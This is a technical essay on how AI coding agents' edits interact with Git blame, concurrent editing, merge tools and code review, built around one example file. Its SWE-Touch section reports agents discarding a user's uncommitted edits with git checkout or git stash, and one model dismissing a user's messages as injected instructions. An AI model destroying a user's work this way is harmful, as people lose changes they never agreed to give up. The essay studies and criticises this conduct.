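Researchers who study how bugs arise often use a method called SZZ. It finds commits that fixed a reported bug, then runs blame on the lines each fix changed or deleted to find the earlier commits that last changed them. As *PR-SZZ* (2022) explains, the original method drops any of these earlier commits that are newer than the bug report.

Suppose an agent reindents `invoice.py` in March, and a developer reports and fixes the skipped item in April. SZZ looks up the `for` line and attributes the bug to the agent's reformat, although the bug had been there since `a1`. If somebody had reported the bug in February, SZZ would drop the reformat because it came after the report, and might find no origin. The first error would inflate the count in a study of how many bugs agents introduce.

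Later versions of SZZ filter out formatting changes and some refactorings, but filtering has the same drawback as skipping a commit. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), which tested the method on the Linux kernel, uses the term "filtering ghost" for cases where SZZ misses the commit that caused a bug because a filter removed it. The filter may remove a commit because it contains a refactoring, for instance, or several unrelated changes. If an agent introduces a bug while tidying code, SZZ could miss the commit for the same reason.

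*Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) compared versions of SZZ with developers' accounts of which commit had caused a bug. The researchers examined 311 fixes for which every version gave the wrong answer. In one case, blame stopped at a commit that had only reverted an earlier change, and running blame again from there found the right commit. Other fixes added lines, and blame can't trace a new line because it has no history. One of these fixes was for a bug introduced by a refactoring in which the developer had left out an `else` branch. Churn is therefore only one of several reasons SZZ fails, and the 311 cases don't show how much it contributes.

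### Records of which lines an AI wrote

Blame shows who made a commit, even if an agent wrote the code, so several companies want to record AI authorship separately. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format. Each record covers a range of lines in one version of a file, labels the lines' author as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can link to the conversation that produced them. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's agent Jules among the proposal's supporters. The proposal was at version 0.1.0 in January, and in April Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams.

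To find out who wrote a line, a tool that follows the proposal runs blame, looks up the record for the commit that blame returns, and finds the range containing the line. So the tool's answer can be wrong whenever blame is wrong. After the rewrite of `invoice.py`, looking up the tax formula would lead to the agent's conversation about the loop, although a developer chose the formula.

A record can also include a hash of the lines, so that tools can recognize them after a move. Changing the indentation would change that hash, unless the tool removes layout first. Cursor's example also has a place to note that a formatter such as Prettier ran, but the note doesn't identify the lines that the formatter changed. Cursor leaves tool builders to decide how to handle rebases and merges.

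Git AI, an open-source program that is now part of OpenAI, already keeps such records. It takes a snapshot before and after each agent edit, attributes the difference to the agent's session, and attaches the result to the next commit as a Git note. To show the author of a line, it runs `git blame`, then looks up the note for each commit in the output.

Reformatting can distort these records in both directions. Git AI's earlier documentation warned that a formatter could cause AI-written lines to be recorded as human-written. Comparing snapshots can cause the opposite error. If an agent fixes the loop and reindents the function, five of the six lines change, and a simple comparison would credit all five to the AI. A company that measures how much of its code agents write would then get an inflated figure.

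Git AI's developers now promise in *Track AI code from prompt to production* that reformatting leaves every line's attribution intact. According to their *Changelog*, they added a test for reformatting by several users after an earlier fault, and fixed miscounts caused by mixed line endings. These are the developers' own accounts, and the promise is a strong one. A rewrite like the one with `sum` is harder to attribute than a reformat because the new line combines a developer's formula with an agent's variable name, so it has no single correct author.

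### Can agents make up for it?

An agent can run a dozen history searches in the time a person takes to read one commit, so a hidden line history may matter less than it used to. *AgentSZZ* (2026), for example, gives a model five Git tools to find the commit that introduced a bug. Besides running blame, the model can search the log for added or removed text and follow the history of a single function. With those tools, an agent could trace a line to before the rewrite of `invoice.py` in two or three steps.

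It would have to know to keep looking, though. The message of `c3` is accurate and seems complete, so an agent that stops there could conclude that nobody gave a reason for taxing the sum. An agent can also explain the code without any history, but it can infer only what the code does, not why, because the rounding problem behind the company's choice appears nowhere in `invoice.py`.

There is some evidence that history helps agents fix bugs. *HAFixAgent* (2025) gives a repair agent information from the commits that blame finds. Blame could trace 71.1% of 854 Java bugs and 87.4% of 501 Python bugs to earlier commits. Nearly all the traceable Java bugs led to a single commit, but 41.6% of the Python ones led to several, and the system has a language model choose one. A reformat among the candidates adds another commit that the model could wrongly choose. With each of three ways of selecting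 history, the agent fixed some bugs that it missed with the others, and the added history didn't raise its costs.

*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of tangled commits. Splitting changes into a series of commits that each run, and giving agents the results of a bisect search, improved repairs for several models without retraining. The researchers caution that having access to history doesn't guarantee that agents use it well, and suggest training them on misleading histories too. They didn't test the effect of commit message quality, which matters most for the tax line.

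These experiments measure bug repair by agents, but not how often developers consult blame or how much time they lose when it leads them to the wrong commit. A team whose commit messages are all "fix" or "update" probably loses little.

A team can also write the reason in a comment next to the code, such as `# tax the sum, not each item`, so that developers and agents see it without searching. This works only as long as an agent that rewrites the function keeps the comment.

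## Agents and people editing the same live file

Ana's rounding edit is safe once she commits it to her own branch. When she and the agent share one copy of `invoice.py`, whoever saves last can erase the other's work without either of them noticing.

### The lost update

Suppose the agent fixes the loop with a whole-file write while Ana is editing the same copy:

| Time | Event | Line 3 on disk | Line 6 on disk |
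| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the file | `for i in items[1:]:` | `return s` |
| 10:00:20 | Ana saves her rounding | `for i in items[1:]:` | `return round(s, 2)` |
| 10:00:40 | The agent writes its version | `for i in items:` | `return s` |

The agent copied line 6 correctly, but from a version that was 40 seconds old. Database programmers call this a lost update, which happens when two writers start from the same version and the second write discards the first. Ana hadn't committed her change, so Git has no record of it.

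An exact targeted edit would have changed only line 3 of the file as it was at 10:00:40 and kept Ana's line 6. If the agent had quoted the whole function as the text to replace, the edit would have failed because line 6 no longer matched, and Ana's line would still have been kept.

Ana can also erase the agent's fix. Her editor keeps a copy of the file in memory, called a buffer. If she opened the file before the agent's edit and saves it afterwards, her editor may write the old loop back. *Data loss warning*, a post on the forum of the coding platform Replit, gives steps to reproduce a similar problem. The agent creates a file, the user adds a line by hand, and the agent adds another. The user's editor doesn't show the agent's line, and the user's next edit erases it.

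Two agents can also overwrite each other's work. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in which two SQL files had the same name but defined different database schemas, and the second silently overwrote the first.

### Checking for changes before writing

The usual protection is a stale-read check. When the agent reads a file, the edit tool records the file's modification time. Before applying an edit, the tool checks the modification time again. If it has changed, the tool rejects the edit and the agent has to reread the file. In the example, the tool would reject the write at 10:00:40, and the agent would see Ana's rounding before its second attempt.

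Web services use the same idea. According to tianpan.co's *The Dual-Writer Race* (2026), a program can include the version token from its last read when it sends a change to Google Calendar, which rejects the change if somebody has edited the event since that read.

The code editor Zed applies the check strictly. Its agent's edit tool (*edit_file_tool.rs*) rejects an edit if the two times differ at all, even though a change to the system clock could have caused the difference. The tool also refuses to edit a file with unsaved changes in the editor, and tells the agent to ask the user whether to keep or discard them.

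Without that second rule, a check of the file on disk doesn't detect what Ana is typing. *Fix Files v2 agent reads ignoring unsaved editor buffers* describes such a bug in another development tool, where agents received the saved file while the user had unsaved edits. The modification time didn't reveal those edits because the file on disk hadn't changed.

The file can also change between the check and the write. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* explains that Claude Code checks twice. The first check comes before the user is asked to approve the edit, so that nobody approves a change based on an old version. The second is needed because Ana could save the file while the user is reading that request. Running the last check immediately before the write shortens the gap to a fraction of a second, but her editor is a separate program and can still save the file in that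 time.

Even a perfect check covers only the file the agent is about to write. Suppose the agent reads `invoice.py` and learns that the function `total` treats a rate of 0.2 as 20%. Ana then changes `total` to take percentages, so callers must now pass 20. The agent writes a new file, `quote.py`, which calls `total(items, 0.2)`. Nobody else has touched `quote.py`, so the check passes, and a quote for 60 before tax comes to 60.12 instead of 72.

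Ana's edit can also be lost after a rejection. The agent sees her change when it rereads the file, but it can still leave the rounding out of its next version.

### Merging edits as people type

tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree* (2026) lists three ways to handle two writers, which are to lock the file, to isolate the writers from each other, or to merge their changes. A lock would keep Ana out of `invoice.py` for as long as the agent needed it, which could be many minutes. Worktrees isolate the writers but postpone the merge. Live collaborative editors merge continuously, and they use one of two techniques to do it.

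Suppose Ana has started changing `total` to accept an order instead of a list. She types `order.` before `items` on line 3 at the same moment as the agent deletes `[1:]`. Counting characters from 0 and leaving out the indentation, the edits are:

```
line 3:  for i in items[1:]:
Ana:     insert "order." at position 9
agent:   delete 4 characters from position 14
```

Each copy of the document applies its own edit immediately and receives the other edit a moment later. By then, Ana's insertion has moved everything after it six places to the right. If her editor still deletes four characters starting at position 14, it removes `.ite` and leaves `for i in orderms[1:]:`.

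Operational transformation adjusts an incoming edit to account for edits the sender hadn't seen. Ana's editor adds six to the agent's position and deletes from position 20. Ana's insertion needs no adjustment in the agent's copy, because it comes before the deletion. Both copies end up with `for i in order.items:`. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) traces the technique to GROVE, an early group editor, and notes that Google Docs uses it.

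The difficulty is writing adjustment rules that work for every combination of edits. According to Zed (2022), its developers tried this approach in 2017 and then chose the other technique, conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs).

A CRDT refers to text in a way that stays valid as other people type. In Zed's version, every piece of inserted text gets a permanent identifier, and later edits refer to places inside that piece. The agent's edit becomes "delete characters 14 to 17 of the original text", which still means `[1:]` however much Ana has typed in front of it. Deleted text is hidden but stays in the data, so Zed can still place an edit that refers to it.

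A deletion hides only the text that its author had seen. Suppose that Ana, instead of typing `order.`, changes `[1:]` to `[10:]` while the agent is deleting the brackets and what's between them. The agent never saw her `0`, so it survives, and both copies now contain:

```python
    for i in items0:
```

The two copies match because a CRDT guarantees that copies that have received the same edits hold the same text, but the program has no variable called `items0`. *AgentRoom* (2026), which lets several coding agents edit a shared workspace at once, relies on the same guarantee. Neither this guarantee nor a Git merge ensures that the resulting text is a working program.

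### When an agent replaces everything

These techniques work well with small edits because that is how people type. They work less well with whole-file writes. The simplest way for a harness to apply a whole-file write to a live document is to delete all the existing text and insert the new version at the top.

Suppose the agent does this to fix the loop, and at the same moment Ana types `round(` and `, 2)` around the `s` on line 6. Her new characters survive because the agent hadn't seen them, but everything around them is now hidden:

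```python
def total(items, rate):
    s = 0
    for i in items:
        s += i.price
    s = s * (1 + rate)
    return s
round(, 2)
```

Python can't load this file. At least Ana can see the stray text and work out what happened.

If she had typed a few seconds earlier, she could have lost her edit. Her keystrokes reach the agent's copy of the document almost immediately, but the model may take half a minute to write out the file. If the harness then deletes everything in the document, it deletes her rounding too, which is an ordinary lost update. *CRDTs are not enough when your coworker is an agent* identifies this delay as a basic problem, because the agent's output depends on a version of the document that no longer exists.

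Replacing everything also causes damage when nobody else is typing. Ana's cursor was next to a character that is now hidden, so it jumps to another part of the file. A colleague's comment on the tax calculation is no longer attached to any visible text. If the editor records who typed each piece of text, the agent becomes the author of all six lines, although it needed to remove only four characters. In Zed, people undo their own edits, so if Ana had typed the tax line earlier, undoing that edit would now change only hidden text.

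### Sending only the differences

A harness can avoid most of this by comparing the text the model read with the text it wrote, and sending only the differences to the document. If the model reproduced everything except `[1:]`, the whole-file write becomes a single deletion of four characters. Ana's rounding, her cursor and the comment on the tax line stay in place.

The harness has to compare the new text with the version the model read, the equivalent of Git's merge base. If it used the current document instead, Ana's rounding would look like something the agent had removed, and the harness would delete it.

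Character-level diffs can also avoid conflicts that Git's line-by-line comparison can't. If the agent switches the function to two-space indentation, the harness deletes the extra spaces at the start of each line. Ana's edit to line 6 is elsewhere in the line, so both changes are kept and the result is `  return round(s, 2)`. Git would report a conflict by default. But if Ana had added a new line indented with four spaces, that line would keep all four, and Python would reject the mixed indentation.

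The comparison can't do much about the rewrite with `sum`, because the agent really did replace most of the function. A comparison by characters might match the old `return s` with the beginning of `return subtotal * (1 + rate)`, in which case the agent's edit is to insert `ubtotal * (1 + rate)` after the `s`. Ana has inserted `, 2)` in the same place. The CRDT puts the two insertions in an order that is the same in every copy, but it doesn't know which order makes sense:

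```python
return round(subtotal * (1 + rate), 2)    # agent's text first
return round(s, 2)ubtotal * (1 + rate)    # Ana's text first
```

The first line is what everyone wanted, but the second isn't valid Python. For an edit this large, it would be better for the harness to show Ana the proposed function and let her decide.

### Agents in current editors

Editors used with agents mostly don't let a person and an agent type freely in the same document. According to *Buffer-Aware Agents*, Cursor and Windsurf put an agent's edits into the editor's buffer instead of writing them straight to disk, so the developer can undo them and doesn't get a warning that the file has changed. The same page reports that Zed's agents also edit through the buffer, but that Zed's system for simultaneous editing supports only people.

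Zed (2025) describes weekly meetings in which the whole company uses that system to edit the same notes, with dozens of cursors in the file. The company still labelled its collaboration features as alpha at the time and hoped to give agents access to the linked history of edits and discussions later.

For now, the agent's edit tool is much more cautious than Zed's shared documents require. It won't edit a file with unsaved changes, which protects Ana's work but rules out simultaneous editing. The tool also runs its checks before a model writes the edit, so they don't cover anything she types while the model is working. If Zed is set to format files on save, the tool formats the entire buffer after the edit.

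Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, built a shared text editor on Yjs, a widely used CRDT, but designed its agents never to edit the text directly. An agent replies in a comment, and a person can append its suggestion, replace the selected text with it or ignore it. One reason for the design was that co-writers can take an edit to their text as criticism.

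Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor for a week. They accepted 136 suggestions that agents made in reply to a person's comment, but only 16 from comments that agents started themselves, partly because a single task could produce more comments than people wanted to read. People took about two minutes on average to accept suggestions they had requested themselves, but an hour to accept those requested by someone else, although a few very long delays raised the second average. After a long delay, a suggestion may no longer fit the text around it.

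The teams wrote essays and papers, but a developer who asks an agent to change 20 files probably won't want to approve each passage in a comment. When a colleague has a file open, though, it is reasonable for the agent to propose changes instead of rewriting the file. *CRDTs are not enough* takes a middle course, in which people edit freely and a coordination layer controls every write by an agent. It points out that people adjust what they do when they see a colleague's cursor in a section, while an agent normally doesn't get that signal.

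### How agents respond to a user's edits

Developers often change code during an agent's session. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users changed code in 59.0% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recorded sessions shared by open-source developers. The figure doesn't measure how often the user and the agent edited the same file or worked at the same time, so it isn't a rate of lost updates.

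Tan and colleagues then tested what agents do when a user's edit is wrong. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran three models on them to find the code that mattered for each fix. A separate agent then wrote plausible edits to that code, averaging seven lines, that conflicted with the fixes. For most of these edits, the researchers confirmed that the tests still failed when they combined the edit with the correct patch.

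The harness inserted the edit when the agent reached that part of the code, and tried again up to two more times if the agent returned to that code. Each time, another model playing a confident but mistaken user wrote a message to the agent. By the third message, the simulated user insisted that the agent stop reverting the change.

Across nine models, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. These are six of them:

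| Model | Solved alone | Solved with conflicting edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

A model's score without the edits was a poor predictor of how much the edits lowered it. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max scored almost the same without the edits, but MiniMax's score dropped nearly three times as much. On two sets of longer tasks, the average drops were smaller, at 4.9 and 3.4 points.

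The interruption itself did little harm. When Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models a helpful partial fix, their average score changed by 0.1 points, whereas conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points. Messages without edits had small and inconsistent effects on the four models tested. Edits without messages lowered the scores of all four, by 1.0 to 9.5 points.

Tan and colleagues also examined 526 runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without the edits. In 63.3% of them, the user's mistake was still active in the final code. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced it with a different mistake, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 classified each run twice, separately, and the two judgments agreed 93.9% of the time.

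Sometimes an agent rejected the user's message but didn't account for the user's edits to the code. In a Django task, Claude Opus 4.8 treated the user's messages as an attempt to plant instructions and ignored them. It wrote a correct fix but left three copies of the user's edit below it, and the bug remained. It would have found the copies by rereading the whole function.

SWE-Touch rewards agents for overruling the user, but Ana's rounding is correct and the agent should keep it. Tan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 typically removed the conflicting edit with `git checkout` or `git stash` and then rewrote the code. In Ana's working copy, `git checkout -- invoice.py` would discard her uncommitted rounding, and `git stash` would set it aside where she might not think to look.

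The test with helpful edits doesn't measure this risk either, because an agent could delete the user's partial fix, write its own version and still pass. All the agents worked through shell commands, so the results also don't show how much a stale-read check would have helped. A test closer to Ana's case would insert a correct but unrelated edit near the bug and count how often that edit was still there when the agent finished.

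## Merging by code structure and by AI

Re-indenting `invoice.py` conflicts with Ana's change to the rounding only because Git compares files line by line. A better merge tool might avoid such conflicts without any change to how the agent works. Researchers have built tools that merge programs by their structure, and developers also ask coding agents to resolve conflicts. Both approaches resolve many conflicts that Git can't, but they also get some merges wrong without reporting a problem, and several of the tools reformat code themselves.

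### Merging syntax trees

A structured merge tool compares syntax trees instead of lines. A syntax tree contains a program's functions, statements and expressions, but not the number of spaces in front of them. The tool parses the base version and both branches' versions, matches corresponding parts of the three trees, merges the changes, and prints the merged tree as text.

Suppose the agent fixes the loop and also switches the file to two-space indentation. Git reports a conflict, but in the trees the agent and Ana each made only one change:

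| Part of `total` | Base | Agent | Ana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the loop runs over | `items[1:]` | `items` | unchanged |
| What the function returns | `s` | unchanged | `round(s, 2)` |
| Everything else | | unchanged | unchanged |

The merged function loops over `items` and returns `round(s, 2)`. The tool can indent it by two or four spaces, as long as it uses the same width throughout. Git's whitespace option avoided the conflict in this merge too, but left one line with the wrong indentation.

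The rewrite with `sum` changes the tree itself. Both branches now have a new expression after `return`, which is `subtotal * (1 + rate)` on the agent's side and `round(s, 2)` on Ana's. The tool can't detect that Ana wants to round whatever the function returns, so at best it can limit the conflict to that expression. Even then, the function will fail if Ana keeps her side of the conflict, because the tool has already accepted the agent's line that defines `subtotal` and removed the lines that define `s`.

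Semistructured merging is a compromise between merging by syntax tree and merging by line. *Spork* (Larsén, Falleri and colleagues, 2022) explains that these tools match larger units such as methods and fields, then merge the contents of each unit line by line. This helps when two people add different methods in the same place, but it doesn't help Ana because she and the agent both edited code inside `total`.

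### Merge tools that reformat code

Printing the merged tree can create formatting churn, because the tree doesn't record the original layout. In an example from Larsén and colleagues, JDime, an older structured tool for Java, changed the indentation from four spaces to two and put a long condition on a single 280-character line. According to Schesch and colleagues, JDime also discards comments, so it would remove a note such as "tax the sum, not each item".

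Larsén and colleagues designed their own tool, Spork, to preserve more of the layout. If a whole method comes from one version of the file, Spork copies its original text. If the method combines changes from both branches, Spork keeps the indentation but otherwise prints the method in a fixed style. In 1,402 merges without conflicts, Spork's output differed from the version the developer committed by a median of 65 lines, compared with 308.5 for JDime. Some of those differences may come from the developers' own edits during the merge, but a colleague with a third branch open could get conflicts from formatting that Spork introduced.

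Mergiraf is a newer open-source tool that follows Spork's design and supports more than 20 programming languages, including Python. According to its manual, *Are you held back by conflicts?*, it first tries an ordinary line-based merge and normally keeps the result if there are no conflicts, which avoids reprinting files that Git could have merged anyway. If one side reformats a function and the other edits it, Mergiraf tries to keep both changes. It can also apply an edit to code that the other branch has moved. In the manual's example, one branch moves a condition into a new method, the other changes a colour in that condition from red to blue, and the merged method has the new colour.

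The manual calls merging layout with content "best-effort" and warns that the formatting will sometimes be imperfect. It recommends enforcing one style with a linter to prevent these conflicts, which suggests that even the developers don't consider the tool a substitute for avoiding needless changes.

### Conflicts avoided and merges broken

A merge tool can reduce conflicts simply by guessing, so a useful comparison also has to count wrong merges. Schesch and colleagues replayed 5,983 merges from Java projects whose tests had passed on both branches. Wrong merges are again those that finish without a conflict but fail to compile or pass the tests:

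| Tool | Correct | Conflict | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Git, ignoring whitespace changes | 48% | 49% | 3% |
| Git, plus rules for imports and version numbers | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Spork | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| IntelliMerge | 24% | 26% | 50% |

Spork left 998 fewer conflicts than Git but produced 486 more wrong merges, so it saves effort over Git only if a wrong merge takes less than about twice the work of a conflict. If a wrong merge takes about six times the work, developers would do no worse merging everything by hand. Every tool probably produced more wrong merges than were counted, because tests miss some mistakes. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests ran only 53% of the code on average.

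Schesch and colleagues' addition to Git, in the third row, is much simpler than Spork. It merges import statements by checking which imports the file uses, and resolves conflicting version numbers by taking the largest. Reordered imports are a common formatting change, so a small rule for imports may help more teams than a full structured merge.

Some of Spork's wrong merges come from bugs. Schesch and colleagues found that it sometimes left out the body of a method, and they spent more than a person-month trying to fix its bugs. Spork's design causes another problem. If one branch deletes a piece of code and the other edits it, Spork deletes the code, including the edit, without reporting a conflict. In a Java version of `invoice.py`, Ana's rounding could disappear this way if Spork treated the agent's rewrite as deleting the old `return` statement and adding a new one. Mergiraf's *Architecture*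 lists a separate check for such cases. Neither Schesch and colleagues nor the next comparison tested Mergiraf, so it isn't clear how much the check improves on Spork's results.

In *On the Correctness of Software Merge*, Mori and Hashimoto (2026) use a stricter definition that doesn't depend on tests, counting a merge as correct if the result parses and contains every edit from both branches and no other changes. On 43,774 merges of individual Java files, Git finished 31,533 without a conflict, of which 40 were wrong. The semistructured tool jFSTMerge finished only 147 more than Git and got over 200 wrong. Mori and Hashimoto's own structured tool, d3j, finished 39,541 and got none wrong.

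That is a large improvement over Git, and it shows that structured merging can be done carefully. However, Mori and Hashimoto wrote the definition, the tool and the program that checks the results, so the count of zero needs independent confirmation. The version of d3j they tested also ignored comments and layout. A merge can meet their definition and still fail to build, because code that calls a renamed function by its old name still parses.

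### Undoing a rename before merging

Better merging of individual files can't help Ben, whose new `refund.py` calls `total`, which the agent has renamed to `invoice_total`. Git uses a merge tool only on files that both branches changed, and only Ben's branch has `refund.py`.

Refactoring-aware tools deal with the rename itself. RefMerge, a research tool for Java, detects refactorings on each branch and temporarily reverses them. On the invoice project, the same method would work like this:

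1. Detect that the agent's branch renamed `total` to `invoice_total`.
2. Undo the rename there, so that both branches use `total`.
3. Merge the branches in the ordinary way.
4. Rename `total` to `invoice_total` throughout the merged project.

The last step also updates `refund.py`. The result is the same as if Ben had run the agent's rename script on his branch before merging, but nobody has to write or share a script. The method only works for changes that a program can recognize and reverse exactly. A rename usually qualifies, but the `sum` rewrite doesn't, because undoing it would also undo the fix.

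IntelliMerge turns each version of a program into a graph of its classes, methods and fields, matches the graphs to find refactorings, and merges them. Its developers reported 59% fewer conflicts and 91% fewer conflicting lines than with Git. Schesch and colleagues point out that the developers tested only merges that involved a refactoring and that Git couldn't complete, and didn't measure how many results were wrong. On the broader sample in the table, half of IntelliMerge's merges were wrong.

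Merge tools have had modest results even on conflicts that involve refactoring. Schesch and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,001 such merges, in which RefMerge completed 6% without a conflict and IntelliMerge 3%. Mori and Hashimoto tried several tools on 2,459 similar merges, and by their definition IntelliMerge got 130 right, Spork 1,063 and d3j 1,150. Spork and d3j, which are general tree-based tools, did better than IntelliMerge, which was designed for refactorings, but each still left more than half of the merges to a person.

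### Giving the conflict to an AI model

Unlike a tree merge, a language model can infer what each side intended. Given both versions of `invoice.py`, a model could reasonably write `return round(subtotal * (1 + rate), 2)`. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Changes to Using Git with coding agents*, says that coding agents "can navigate the most Byzantine of merge conflicts". He describes an agent repairing a failed cherry-pick for him, and suggests having the agent run the project's tests before it completes a merge. His claim is an experienced user's opinion and isn't backed by measurements.

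Benchmarks give less impressive figures. In Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Merge-Bench*, models tried to resolve 7,938 conflicts from 1,439 repositories in 11 programming languages. The prompt told them to leave the conflict in place if they were unsure. Schesch and Ernst then compared each answer with the developer's resolution, ignoring comments and most differences in spacing:

| Model | Same code as the developer | Different code | Conflict left in place |
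| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% |
| o3 Pro | 45.1% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.8% | 34.5% | 20.4% |
| Grok 4 | 31.7% | 20.9% | 47.3% |

Different code isn't necessarily wrong, since two people can resolve the same conflict in different ways. But that column also includes the wrong resolutions, which look finished because they have no conflict markers. Schesch and Ernst calculate that if a bad resolution does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, every model they tested on Java does more harm than good. Their own figures show one exception, Grok 4, which does slightly more good than harm because it left 42% of the Java conflicts alone. The calculation is probably too harsh, because it counts every different answer as bad.

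Newer models did somewhat better on a smaller test. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) used 49 Java conflicts in which the two sides' changes were incompatible. GPT-5.4 matched the developer's resolution in 55% of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 59%, compared with 37% for the best of five older merge tools. Most of the difference came from conflicts that the older tools left unresolved. When JDime, one of those tools, produced a resolution, it matched the developer's 55% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4.

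Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided which answers matched. Shen first tested it on 292 resolutions that people had already graded. It never accepted one that people had rejected, but it rejected about a third of those they had accepted, so the two models' real success rates may be higher. With only 49 conflicts, the difference between the two models means little.

Neither benchmark quite tests Willison's claim. The models saw the conflict and some surrounding code, but they couldn't explore the repository, read the commits behind each change or run the tests. An agent can do all three, and today's agents also use stronger models. The benchmarks still show that models often answer confidently when they don't have enough information, and an agent that resolves a conflict without looking further would have the same problem.

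### Who checks the resolution

Willison relies on tests, but tests can miss a lost edit. Suppose an agent resolves Ana's conflict by keeping `return subtotal * (1 + rate)` and dropping her rounding. The test that expects 72 still passes, because rounding doesn't change 72. Only a test with a total that needs rounding would fail, and Ana may not have written one yet.

A second model isn't a reliable substitute for a parser either. Five of the resolutions in Shen's study didn't parse or declared something twice. The judging model accepted four of them, but an ordinary program found all five. Such a program can't determine whether the rounding should be there, so the best person to check that is Ana, who made the change and knows what it was for.

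She also needs to check whether the agent changed anything else, because an agent that opens the file to resolve a conflict could tidy the code again. Shen's setup prevents this by letting the model replace only the conflicting passage, but an agent with ordinary editing tools has no such limit. In *Merge-Bench*, about a tenth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's matching resolutions differed from the developer's in comments or layout, which hints that the problem is real, although the developer may have made some of those changes.

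Developers make extra changes during merges too. Mori and Hashimoto examined 2,582 merges that developers had resolved by hand. In 328 of them, their tool could merge the code correctly, but the version the developer committed didn't meet their definition of a correct merge. In all 50 of these that they inspected, the developer had added code that the merge didn't require. If the sample is typical, developers add such code in about one in eight hand-resolved merges.

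Ana can look for such additions with `git show --remerge-diff`. This command repeats the merge and shows how the committed result differs from the one Git produced by itself, which includes the conflict markers. For her conflict, the output should show only the removal of the markers and the changes that left the `return` line in its final form. A renamed variable elsewhere in the file would show up as a separate change.

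### What a perfect merge can't fix

Even if a tool could combine any two sets of changes correctly, somebody would still have to review the agent's pull request before the merge. A diff tool that compares syntax trees, such as Difftastic, can hide the re-indentation from the reviewer, but it has to show the `sum` rewrite because that changes the syntax tree.

The merge wouldn't restore the tax line's history either. A tool that reprints code can also hide the history of lines that nobody meant to change, because `git blame` credits a line to the merge if it matches neither branch.

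Ana's knowledge of the code would also be out of date. Suppose she planned to add a discount for individual items next, and knew it belonged in the loop, just before `s += i.price`. She merges the agent's branch without a conflict and her rounding is still there, but the loop is gone. She has to reread the function to work out where the discount goes now.

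## Whether an agent should change only what the task needs

Merge tools and formatters deal with unrelated changes after the agent has made them. The agent could also leave them out. The argument for doing so in files that other people edit has four premises:

1. The agent usually can't see other people's unfinished work.
2. Each extra changed line may cost something to people who didn't agree to it.
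3. Most of the benefit of a clean-up is still available later, as a separate change.
4. The person who made the request can't consent for everyone else.

So the agent should by default make only the change the task needs and propose the rest. In `invoice.py`, it would remove `[1:]` and mention in its final message that `s` could have a clearer name and that `sum` could replace the loop. The developer can accept these suggestions, decline them, or wait until Ana has merged her rounding change.

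### What the agent can see

An agent that can run Git commands isn't as blind as the argument assumes. It can look for other people's work on a file before editing it:

```
git fetch
git log --oneline --remotes --not origin/main -- invoice.py
```

The second command lists commits that change `invoice.py` on any fetched branch and aren't yet in the main branch. If Ana has pushed her branch to the server, her commit appears in the list. GitHub's command-line tool can also list open pull requests, including those from outside contributors.

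Some projects ask people to make a similar check. The Linux kernel guide *Posting patches* recommends using Git to see who else has modified a file, and sending the patch to developers who might be working in the same area. It also encourages developers to share complex work before it is finished.

An empty list, however, is only weak evidence that nobody else is editing the file. Ana may have commits she hasn't pushed or changes she hasn't committed. She could also start tomorrow, while the agent's pull request is waiting for review. So an empty list isn't much of a reason to tidy the surrounding code, though finding someone else's work is a good reason to leave it alone.

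It is fair to expect this restraint from agents even though developers in Tian and colleagues' data mixed refactoring into their fixes more often. A developer who wants to rename `total` may have heard in a meeting that Ben is working on refunds, and can ask him, while an agent can usually ask only the person who typed the request.

### What an extra line costs

Shared formatters and better merge tools make extra changes less disruptive, which is a good objection to barring agents from changing layout. They don't help much with the `sum` rewrite or a renamed function, and reviewers still have to read both.

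Extra changes can also hurt the person who asked for the fix. The kernel documentation warns that if one patch fixes a critical security bug, rearranges some structures and reformats the code, reviewers may pass it over and the fix will be lost. *Code Changes Should Be Small or Mechanical* (Public Object, 2023) calls refactoring good and often necessary, but its author admits to making mistakes when refactoring. When a large pull request changes how a program behaves, the author finds it "difficult and stressful" to work out why.

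The extra work also doesn't seem to help agents finish the task. Tian and colleagues found that agents' patches with refactorings were less likely to compile and no more likely to resolve the issue, but refactorings that removed code were associated with better results. These associations may not be causal, since a difficult issue could lead to both more refactoring and more failures.

Another objection is that clean-ups also benefit people who didn't ask for them. Ana will read the clearer names for years, and the one-line fix could have conflicted with her work too. But the fix is urgent, because wrong invoices go out every day until it's made. Changing the name to `subtotal` would be about as useful next week as today, and would cause Ana much less trouble once she has merged her branch.

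### Whether a clean-up can wait

Fowler (2011) argues in *Opportunistic Refactoring* that developers should fix unclear code when they see it, or at least within a few minutes, because changes they put off often never get made. Small improvements then build up in the code that people visit most, where clean code is most valuable.

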